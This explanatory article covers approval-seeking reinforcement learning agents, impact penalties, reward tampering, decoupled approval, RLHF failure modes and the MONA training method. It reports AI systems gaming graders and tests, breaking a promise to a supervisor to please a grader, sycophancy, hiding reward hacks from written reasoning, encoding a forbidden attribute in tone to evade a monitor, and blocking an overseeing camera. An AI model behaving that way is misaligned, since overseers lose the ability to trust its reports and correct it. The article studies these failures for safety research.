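# Approval-seeking behaviour in reinforcement learning agents and impact penalties

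## Agents, rewards, overseers and side effects

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a number, called the reward, and a learning rule then makes well-rewarded actions more likely. An agent may also have an overseer, the person or system that judges its actions and can correct it or switch it off. Approval is the overseer's favourable judgement of an action, whether the overseer gives it or the agent only predicts it. An agent is approval-seeking when it chooses actions because it expects them to win approval.

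Impact penalties address a different worry, that an agent will damage something else while completing its task. Such a penalty reduces the agent's reward according to how much its action changes things. The best-known one, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures changes in what the agent could still achieve. An overseer who switches the agent off takes nearly all of that away, so an agent under this penalty has a reason to consider its overseer's reactions, even though it was not told to seek approval. The penalty's effect is less obvious for an agent that does not seek approval and is only trying to win a game or finish a job, because winning can change a great deal or almost nothing of what the penalty measures.

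### Rewards and values

The standard model, as Barto sets it out in *Reinforcement Learning*, divides time into steps. At each step the agent receives a description of the current state and executes one of the actions open to it there. One step later it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: for every state, a probability for each possible action. Learning adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

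return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the agent gives later rewards more weight.

The action value, or Q-value, Q*(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. It equals the expected next reward plus γ times the highest Q* in the next state, so an algorithm can work out the values backwards from the rewards. An agent that knows Q* doesn't need to plan, because it can simply take the action with the highest value.

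Suppose a robot stands on a tiled floor, with a goal square two squares to its right and a vase on the square between. The designer gives a reward of 1 when the robot arrives at the goal square, which ends the task, and 0 at every other step. With γ = 0.9, the robot's options for its first step look like this:

| First step | Step on which the robot reaches the goal | Q* |
|---|---|---|
| Move right, through the vase | 2 | 0.9 |
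| Do nothing | 3 | 0.81 |
| Move up, to go round the vase | 4 | 0.729 |

The robot breaks the vase because the vase appears nowhere in the calculation. Raising γ to 0.99 shrinks the advantage of the short route from 0.171 to about 0.02, but the robot still breaks the vase, because an optimiser chooses the higher value however small the difference. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made the general point in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, using a similar robot and a vase of water. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, and an agent optimising it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain.

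The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, and in this room any penalty above 0.171 makes the robot take the long way round. But Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such side effect beforehand. Impact penalties are meant to work without such a list.

### What counts as a side effect

A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and the reward does not cover. For example, a robot causes a side effect if it breaks a vase it could have walked around. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has worked on measuring side effects, gives nearly the same definition on the AI safety podcast AXRP, where she describes them as impacts that are unnecessary for the agent's objective.

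Whether an effect counts as a side effect depends on whether the task needed it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase while crossing a room with breaking eggs to make an omelette. Both are irreversible, but the robot can cross the room without breaking the vase and cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. The paper proposes separating the two cases by the size of the penalty, which should outweigh the small gain from a shortcut that breaks the vase but not the large reward for an omelette. This method does not identify which effects a task needs, so the same penalty would let the robot break the vase if the shortcut were worth enough.

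Some researchers use the term "negative side effects" to mean only side effects that people do not want. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. An agent with a legitimate objective can do this sort of damage because it lacks some knowledge about the world.

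Side effects probably cannot be defined without reference to human wishes. On AXRP, Krakovna recalls an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care if the water was ordinary, but they might if it was some special kind. She thinks a measure of impact probably cannot be both useful and neutral about values, but she sees no great need for neutrality, since designers can build some information about preferences into the measure.

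Side effects also differ from reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes and hacks that reward by disabling its own vision so that it finds none. If the robot instead cleans properly but knocks over a vase to clean faster, it has earned its reward and caused a side effect.

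### Doing nothing, and what an agent could do

To measure how much an action changes the environment, one needs something to compare it with, usually the null action, which means doing nothing for one step. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), the paper on AUP, assumes that the agent always has a null action available. Krakovna and colleagues define it as an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for that step. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of small test environments, reports that most approaches at the time measured side effects against a baseline of inaction.

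Doing nothing is easy to specify on a grid, but it may not be elsewhere. Amodei and colleagues point out that suddenly stopping is far from passive for a robot carrying a heavy box, and Krakovna concedes that "doing nothing" has no clear definition in the real world. Alexander Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*, argues in another episode of AXRP that an environment shaped like a branching tree has no null action, because every step takes the agent further along one branch and rules out others.

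Attainable utility is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from now on if it tried its best. Formally, it is the optimal value function of the reward function that expresses the goal. It is the same kind of quantity as the Q-values in the table, but one can compute it for any goal, including goals the agent will never pursue. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 when the robot sets the intact vase on a shelf, which takes five steps. If the robot does nothing now and starts on the next step, the reward arrives on step six and is discounted to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the robot walks through the vase, the attainable utility of that goal is 0. The drop from 0.59 to 0 reflects the breakage even though the robot had no plans to move the vase in either case, and AUP turns such differences into a penalty.

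Turner and colleagues expect that preserving an agent's ability to pursue one auxiliary goal will also preserve its ability to pursue many others. Breaking a vase interferes with every objective that involves vases, and spilling paint interferes with every objective that involves a clean floor. The affected objectives may include the one the designer would have written if they had been more careful.

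The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out a gap in this reasoning to Turner. Breaking a vase seems bad because its owner can no longer display it, but attainable utility measures the loss to the robot. Turner replied that a designer can specify a robot's abilities far more easily than a human's. He also argued that people can lose only so much if they can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing once corrected. He granted that a robot's abilities may differ from a human's. For example, a robot might be able to get through more coffee per minute than its owner.

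### Three routes by which approval reaches a choice

If the vase's owner is also in the room, her approval can affect the robot's choice as a reward, as a prediction, or as a fact about the world that determines whether the robot keeps running.

She can score the robot's behaviour during training, using her approval as the reward. If she gives 1 when the robot arrives with the vase intact and 0 when it arrives with the vase broken, the detour is worth 0.729 and the short route is worth 0. The learning rule then uses her scores to shape the robot's policy. She may have stopped scoring by the time the robot works alone, in which case it just follows the policy her scores produced.

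Alternatively, the designer can build approval into the decision rule. At each step, the robot estimates how highly the owner would rate each available action if she considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It does not add up future rewards, and the owner does not have to rate the action herself because the robot predicts her judgement. A chess program built this way would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best moves.

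In the last case, nothing in the robot's design mentions the owner. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal square, as at the start, but if the vase breaks, the owner will, with probability p, switch the robot off before it gets any further. The short route is now worth 0.9 × (1 − p), which is less than the long route's 0.729 when p exceeds 0.19. A robot rewarded only for reaching the goal square will therefore go round the vase if it thinks the owner is more than 19 per cent likely to switch it off. AUP strengthens this incentive, because being switched off changes what an agent can achieve.

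All three robots may behave identically while the owner watches but differently when she leaves the house. For the robot that avoided the vase to stay switched on, p drops to zero and the short route is best again. The robot that predicts her considered judgement still takes the detour, provided it predicts what she would think of the action rather than what she will find out. Nobody can tell from the scores alone what the robot that learned from them will do, because "go round vases" and "go round vases while someone is watching" earned the same reward as long as she was always in the room.

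### Whether a trained agent wants reward

That uncertainty affects how to read every argument about the incentives a reward or penalty gives an agent. Textbooks tend to treat reward as the agent's purpose. *Foundations of Computational Agents*, for instance, lists maximising discounted reward as the agent's goal. Turner used to write this way too, but has since attached warnings to his early essays on AUP. He came to think that reward shapes behaviour and does not define a goal. When a trainer presses a button because a robot has put litter in a bin, the update strengthens whatever computations led to that action, and those are mostly about litter, so the robot need not acquire any interest in the button.

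A much-cited experiment fits his account. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, so high reward had selected for behaviour that was merely correlated with it.

Barto notes, however, that Q-learning, a common algorithm for estimating Q*, converges to the true values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its learning steps shrink at a suitable rate. An agent that then picks the action with the highest value maximises reward by construction. The vase room has few enough squares for such thorough exploration to be realistic. Turner replies that no agent in the real world explores so thoroughly, since trying everything once would soon destroy it. The dispute is unresolved, and a forum question, *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization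 Target?*, records the writer Gwern's contrary view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

Turner acknowledged in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* that language models complicate his case. They are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. He now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect it to emerge from ordinary training as a model's main aim. He also does not accept a model's written reasoning as proof that it pursues reward directly. A model that writes about getting "higher reward" might mean only that it should do well, or it might be seeking reward for some further purpose.

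*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far, which does not rely on what models write. The researchers took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader (the automated process that scores the model's outputs) that rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave the models a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

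A late snapshot broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Both early figures were well below that snapshot's rate before it saw any documents, probably because documents about honesty made the model more likely to consider honesty, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either alone. That gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over the run, which shows that the model's beliefs about its grader came to affect its behaviour much more.

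This is evidence against the strongest reading of Turner's caveat, that trained agents largely ignore reward, but it does not refute the caveat itself. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as sensitivity to beliefs about the grader, and their measure does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being modified. In a shorter account of the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they also warn against inferring reward-seeking from reward hacking. A narrow learned habit, with no reasoning about reward, may lead a model to add a marker that skips difficult software tests.

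Arguments about incentives are therefore about idealised optimisers, which find the policy with the highest score and follow it. Most of the agents in Turner and colleagues' gridworld experiments came close to this ideal, because they planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their surroundings. A language model partway through training is further from the ideal, but the o3 results suggest that it can get closer as training continues.

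## What agents learn when approval is the reward

An agent can maximise either the approval it predicts or the approval it receives, and these two goals lead to different behaviour once the agent can influence its overseer.

### Predicted ratings and received ratings

In 2014 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that takes the action it expects its overseer would rate highest, like the robot that predicts its owner's considered judgement. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents* he names the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh. Because Arthur works from predictions, Hugh can oversee many such agents at once. Arthur can also predict how Hugh would rate an action if he had assistants, the benefit of hindsight and far more time than he could really spend on each decision.

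Arthur takes only actions that look good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker judge limits what Arthur does. But Christiano expects design errors to do less harm. If Hugh were apathetic and judged proposals superficially, Arthur would do a half-hearted job, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem from Hugh.

Arthur's behaviour depends heavily on how Hugh rates actions. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, when Arthur believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give −1,000 for driving onto a collapsing bridge, the expected rating of crossing falls to about −9, so Arthur stays put.

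If Arthur's reward is the sum of the ratings Hugh actually gives over time, anything that raises those ratings counts as success, including a change in Hugh. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) describes a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and optimises the answers. The assistant may learn to make the user's preferences easier to satisfy, or to get the user into the habit of giving high ratings.

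Suppose an assistant earns 6 points a day for honest help. It could instead spend a week coaxing its user, earning only 2 points a day, after which the same help would earn 9. The assistant would lose 28 points that week compared with helping honestly, but it would recover them within ten days and earn 3 extra points a day from then on. An agent that predicts considered judgements has no such incentive, because it evaluates the coaxing by what the user would think of it after long reflection and does not count the higher ratings that would follow.

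In practice the two designs are harder to separate, because Arthur needs some source of information about Hugh's judgement. In one version, Arthur predicts the ratings that Hugh may enter after the event. Christiano says that Arthur would not try to manipulate those ratings, but notes that what Hugh does later depends on what Arthur does now. An action that changed Hugh's mind could therefore receive a high predicted rating.

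Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a version of the idea that Christiano thought programmers could already write. One learning program proposes actions, and the system executes 99 per cent of them immediately. For the rest, a second program may challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator with AI assistants scores both the proposal and the challenge, and the system discards the proposal and asks for a new one. Christiano concedes that more sophisticated systems may find unintended ways to make the operator express approval. He had earlier recommended passing proposals through a less intelligent filter, but withdrew the idea because the other programs might communicate with the filter implicitly. One remedy he suggests is to apply approval to the agent's internal reasoning as well as its actions.

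### Asking about one action and taking another

When the operator scores a proposal that the system then discards, executing the proposal cannot affect its own score. Uesato and colleagues build a similar separation into ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method, decoupled approval, repeats these steps:

1. The agent observes the current state.
2. It draws an action at random from its policy and executes it.
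3. It draws another action, called the query, from the same policy, independently of the one it executed. It asks the overseer to rate the query.
4. It receives the rating, which the executed action may have distorted.
5. The learning rule uses the rating to adjust the probability of the query, and makes no direct use of the executed action.

The overseer's rating is supposed to account for an action's long-term consequences, so the agent does not need to add up future ratings. Its discount factor is 0, and it favours the action with the highest expected approval at this step. MONA, a later training method, also uses this idea.

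Consider an agent that can either work, which its overseer rates at 1, or press a button, which the overseer rates at 0. The button adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives next. Suppose the agent currently chooses each action half the time. It then receives these ratings:

| Query | Rating if the agent worked | Rating if the agent pressed the button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 11 | 6 |
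| Press the button | 0 | 10 | 5 |

An ordinary agent receives ratings only for what it has just done. It gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button. The decoupled agent is rated on all four combinations of action and query. Pressing the button raises the average rating for each query by 5 points, so working stays 1 point ahead, as in the overseer's true ratings.

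In the general proof, Uesato and colleagues write the agent's rating as δ(s, k) + c(s′), where δ(s, k) is the overseer's true approval of query k in state s, and c(s′) is a distortion that depends on the next state s′. In a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy's probabilities directly, the update multiplies this rating by the direction that makes k more likely. Because the agent draws the query independently of the executed action, the distortion's average contribution is the average distortion times the average direction. The average direction is zero, since making one action more likely always makes others less likely. On average, the agent therefore learns exactly as it would if the ratings had not been distorted.

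The paper also proves that, in a version of Q-learning, the differences between the agent's estimates converge to the differences in the overseer's true approval, so the agent ends up ranking actions as the overseer does. This version has to correct for how often the agent asks about each action, because otherwise it can converge to tampering.

Both results assume that a distortion shifts every rating in a given state by the same amount. Some restriction is unavoidable, because no algorithm could learn from the ratings if tampering replaced them all with the same number. But this assumption excludes many realistic cases, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. The button satisfies it, but the proofs do not cover an assistant that persuades its user to prefer easy requests, the kind of influence that motivated the method, because such persuasion raises the ratings of some actions more than others.

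Uesato and colleagues tested the algorithms in a simulated three-dimensional world where agents collect apples. The world stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can move. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

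| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with rewards the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

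The last row shows roughly how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it gains nothing by it. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate, but most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from maximising only immediate approval, without decoupling. Agents that did this tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not seek out opportunities to tamper. Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising from this, since in another environment a single action might be enough to tamper.

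The penalty for detected tampering failed even though the detector had performed well on an agent that had not trained against it. The 78 per cent figure is rather uncertain, because the standard agent's results varied by about 20 per cent between runs. The approval in these experiments came from a neural network that had already learned the task from its true rewards, which gave it more information than a human overseer would have.

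### Raters who see only part of what happens

An agent can win undeserved approval without tampering with the ratings if the rater cannot see everything the agent does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. In a simple form of RLHF, people choose which of two courses of action they think is better. A program fits a reward function to their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent to maximise that reward.

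The usual theory assumes that raters see everything and are more likely to choose the better option when the difference is large. Lang and colleagues suppose instead that a rater sees only some of what happened and estimates the rest. Her choices then reveal how good each course of action looks to her, and standard RLHF trains the agent to maximise that. The paper compares the resulting policy with the one that is truly best, and defines two ways in which it can go wrong:

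- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent looks better than it would under the best policy, and the rater overestimates it by more.
- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the agent by less than she would under the best policy, but the agent does the task worse.

Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, explained deceptive inflation and overjustification to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* using the example of his parents telling him to clean the house when he wanted to play. He could have swept the dirt under the couch, which would have been deceptive inflation. He could also have carried his broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents would see him working while they watched television, which would have been overjustification.

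Here is the same situation with a robot, where a properly clean room is worth 10 to its owner:

| What the robot does | True value | Owner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Owner out: puts the dirt from one room in the bin | 10 | 10 |
| Owner out: sweeps the dirt in two rooms under the furniture | 0 | 20 |
| Owner watching television: goes straight upstairs and cleans a room | 10 | 4 |
| Owner watching television: carries its broom past her, then cleans the room | 7 | 7 |

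When the owner is out, the robot has time to clean one room or hide the dirt in two. She never looks under the furniture, so she assumes that any room with a clear floor is clean. When she is at home, she cannot see upstairs, and if she has not seen the robot, she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it is working. Showing her the broom removes her doubt but interrupts her programme, which loses the robot 3 points. Training on her estimates therefore favours hiding the dirt over cleaning, by 20 points to 10, and showing her the broom over working unseen, by 7 to 4.

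More trust would not solve the second problem. If she thought an unseen robot was more than 70 per cent likely to be working, the robot would no longer raise its rating by showing her the broom. But it could then earn the same rating by standing idle upstairs as by cleaning there, since she cannot tell the two apart.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever RLHF produces a policy that is worse than the best policy but looks better to the rater. They assume that the same events always produce the same observations. The rater's average estimate equals the true average value, plus her average overestimate, minus her average underestimate. Compared with the best policy, the trained one has a higher estimate and a lower true value. So the overestimate has gone up, which is deceptive inflation, or the underestimate has gone down, which is overjustification,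 or both.

Emmons told Filan that the definitions deliberately leave out what goes on inside the agent, and that trial and error is enough to produce the behaviour, so the agent doesn't need to think about the rater. The result is therefore relevant even if Turner is right that trained agents need not want reward. Filan thought overjustification might not be so bad, since someone who worries about what their AI is doing may be willing to give up some performance to stay well informed.

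The paper's experiments use simulated raters and a program that installs software. In one task, the program can skip a difficult installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it while suppressing error messages. A rater who finds no message in the log cannot tell whether the program skipped the installation or hid a failure. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, training favours suppressing the errors. In a second task, a successful installation normally leaves no message. A suspicious rater teaches the program to produce a long log that she would rather not read, while a trusting one can teach it to skip the installation. The behaviour changed at the levels of suspicion that the theory predicted, apart from four mismatches in the second task.

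The learning algorithm did better in three of four test cases when it was told what the rater can see and what she believes when she sees it, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those improvements to luck. In the fourth case, her choices contained too little information, because a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the program suppressed errors. No number of comparisons can therefore reveal how much she would object to the suppression. The method also requires a description of the rater's beliefs, which nobody has for real people.

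### Sycophancy in language models

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to affirm a user's view even when the facts or good judgement count against it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how rewarding approval can produce it. If raters tend to prefer answers that accept their premises, the reward function fitted to their preferences favours agreement, and optimising the model for that reward makes it agree more. The paper identifies a form of rater bias that predicts when the reward function will favour agreement over correctness. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same process and notes that models learn to insert phrases such as "you're right that" regardless of the content.

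A common test is to challenge a model when it is right. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. The researchers replied to each correct answer with one of 11 challenges, such as "That's wrong!", and counted how often the model changed its answer. They found that a model can learn to abandon correct answers from preference data unrelated to agreement, depending on which other model, the "teacher", generated the data. Removing examples of flattery from the data may therefore not be enough to prevent it.

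Sycophancy also has causes other than human preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures it at successive stages of training in three families of open models, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. Overall, sycophancy rose from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, to the final model in every family. But two forms, validating the user's feelings and avoiding direct advice, rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers and approval is not used as a reward. Another form, accepting the way a user frames a question, was already present in the base models.

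The paper also found that all the base models had high rates of "regressive" sycophancy, in which a model gives way to a wrong answer. Base models scored low on a separate test of agreement with users' opinions, but those scores are harder to interpret because some of the responses were malformed. Training on approval can strengthen sycophancy, but a sycophantic answer is weak evidence that a model learned approval-seeking from its reward.

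### Models trained against an automatic judge

Language models also train against automatic graders. In experiments on o3, Højmark and colleagues found that a late snapshot's honesty had come to depend on what it believed its grader rewarded. They also ran a less dramatic test of the same tendency, giving the models false beliefs about who preferred which coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Neither style is better, so a model has little reason to change style except to please someone.

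Over the training run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it is unlikely that later snapshots had simply become more obedient to any authority. The trend towards the grader is an average across 14 sets of coding tasks, and it was clear on some sets but uncertain on others.

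Højmark and colleagues also tested models that had learned to reward hack. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Learning to cheat on tests seems to make models more responsive to their graders in general, but the size of the effect differed greatly between these two.

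The course project *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this result to show what caused the effect in o3.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. Less cheating is an improvement whatever the reason, but it does not show that a model has stopped seeking its grader's approval, because a model that seeks approval will also avoid cheating if it expects the grader to penalise it.

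### A penalty that fell on written reasoning

A judge's disapproval can accidentally affect the evidence that people use to check a model. This evidence includes the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's October 2026 account of its safety work on that model, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to this reasoning as well. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

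Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. Someone reading only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

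That last figure is a share of the hacks, so it understates the growth in unmentioned hacks if the total also grew. If hacks increased by 26 per cent, as the associated features did, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model's silence about hacking. The result with the penalty resembles deceptive inflation, since the model came to look better while its behaviour got somewhat worse. Trial and error could have produced this without any intention to conceal.

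## Training on approval one step at a time

An agent that plans ahead can earn high ratings by first changing the conditions under which its overseer will rate it. In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a training method that stops rewarding such preparations. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because training adjusts each action using only the reward for that action. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer bases it on a forecast of how useful the action will be in the long run. MONA builds on Christiano's approval-directed agents and resembles decoupled approval.

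### The two objectives

An ordinary agent learns to maximise its return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, but a MONA agent, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define it in *MONA*, learns to maximise only this:

r₁ + A₁

Here r₁ is the reward for the action's immediate result, and A₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. An ordinary agent can learn to take steps that earn no immediate reward, because the learning algorithm credits them with the later rewards they make possible, even if nobody understands the connection. Under MONA, a preparatory step earns credit only if the overseer thinks it is useful.

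Suppose an agent must write tests for a program and then write the program. The overseer rates the tests from 0 to 1, and the reward for the program is the share of those tests that it passes. The agent can write thorough tests or ten copies of one trivial test. The overseer does not foresee any trick, but gives the copies a slightly lower rating because they look odd. With γ at 1, the figures might be:

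| Tests | Rating for the tests | Reward for the program | Ordinary return | What MONA counts at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Trivial | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The ordinary agent learns to write trivial tests because they lead to a total reward of 1.7, compared with 1.4 for thorough tests. MONA compares only the first-step rewards, 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.7 for trivial ones, so it reinforces thorough tests. It trains the second step separately, and an agent that faces thorough tests has to write better programs to raise its score. MONA would still reward a trivial program if the agent reached the second step with trivial tests, but it prevents the exploit by no longer rewarding the agent for setting it up in the first step.

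Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of trick multi-step reward hacking, which they define as an undesired strategy whose high return depends on at least two steps that would not have been enough individually. They also use causal diagrams to prove a result about incentives. In these diagrams, an agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is maximising. Such chains run through every later state and reward for an ordinary agent, but only through the current state, reward and approval for a MONA agent. The MONA agent therefore has no incentive to arrange its future approval, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive.

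### Three test environments

The first experiment used the same task as the example above. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The agent wrote ten tests for each problem, and a second copy of the model rated their validity and correctness. The agent then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed. This reward counted ten times as much as the test rating. Both training methods used the same rewards, and the researchers ran each method ten times.

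The ordinary agent scored higher on its own tests and lower on good tests the researchers had held back. After about 500 training steps, it typically wrote one trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It also tried trivial tests during training but did not learn to rely on them.

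This success depended partly on the rater. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan objected to Lindner, one of the paper's authors, that trivial tests are correct, so a rater that checks for correctness should score them as highly as thorough ones. Lindner agreed that MONA would then not favour either kind. He thought the rating model probably also favoured more comprehensive tests, although its instructions did not mention this, and he argued that a human overseer would do the same. The team did not run the experiment with a rater that rewarded correctness alone. Such a rater might even favour trivial tests, since they are harder to get wrong.

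In the second experiment, the same model assessed invented loan applications. It first summarised an application, while a monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the summary. A decision received a reward of 1 if it matched the label in the data and −1 otherwise. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the label, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

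The MONA agent scored about 0.4 and the ordinary agent scored higher, though neither drew a significant penalty from the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the loan as small compared with her income for a Welsh applicant, who should be accepted according to the data. For an otherwise identical English applicant, who should be rejected, it stressed how little disposable income she had.

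The reward for correct decisions seems to have been enough to make the agent encode nationality in the tone of its summary, even without a monitor penalizing explicit mentions. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The agent still did not mention it and still encoded it in the tone. They think the model was disinclined to mention nationality even before training.

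The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to deliver only one. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then deliver both. The researchers set the approval for each action to the reward that an expert policy, which never blocks the camera, could expect to collect afterwards. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval because this expert would deliver only one box anyway.

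Camera Dropbox is simple enough that the researchers could vary the agent's horizon, the number of steps ahead it optimises, from 1 (MONA) to 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning). With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended at a horizon of 1 and began to block the camera as the horizon grew. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons. Lindner recalled this range as roughly 5 to 15 steps and told Filan that the errors had done much less harm than he expected. He also called random errors a fairly benign kind, because a consistent bias in the overseer could reward the first step of a hack every time.

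Another run started from an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA trained it to stop in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the intended behaviour. MONA makes agents less likely to discover a hack, and this run shows that it can also remove one that an agent has already learned.

### Forecasts and results

For MONA to work, the approval must depend on how good an action looks beforehand and not on how it turns out. In a post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that the overseer may ask the agent for an explanation or spend thousands of hours researching the likely consequences, but must not try the action and see what happens. The paper lists six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

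| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Excludes plans the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Excludes plans whose value the overseer cannot see |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
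| Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Permits every hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | Amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning |

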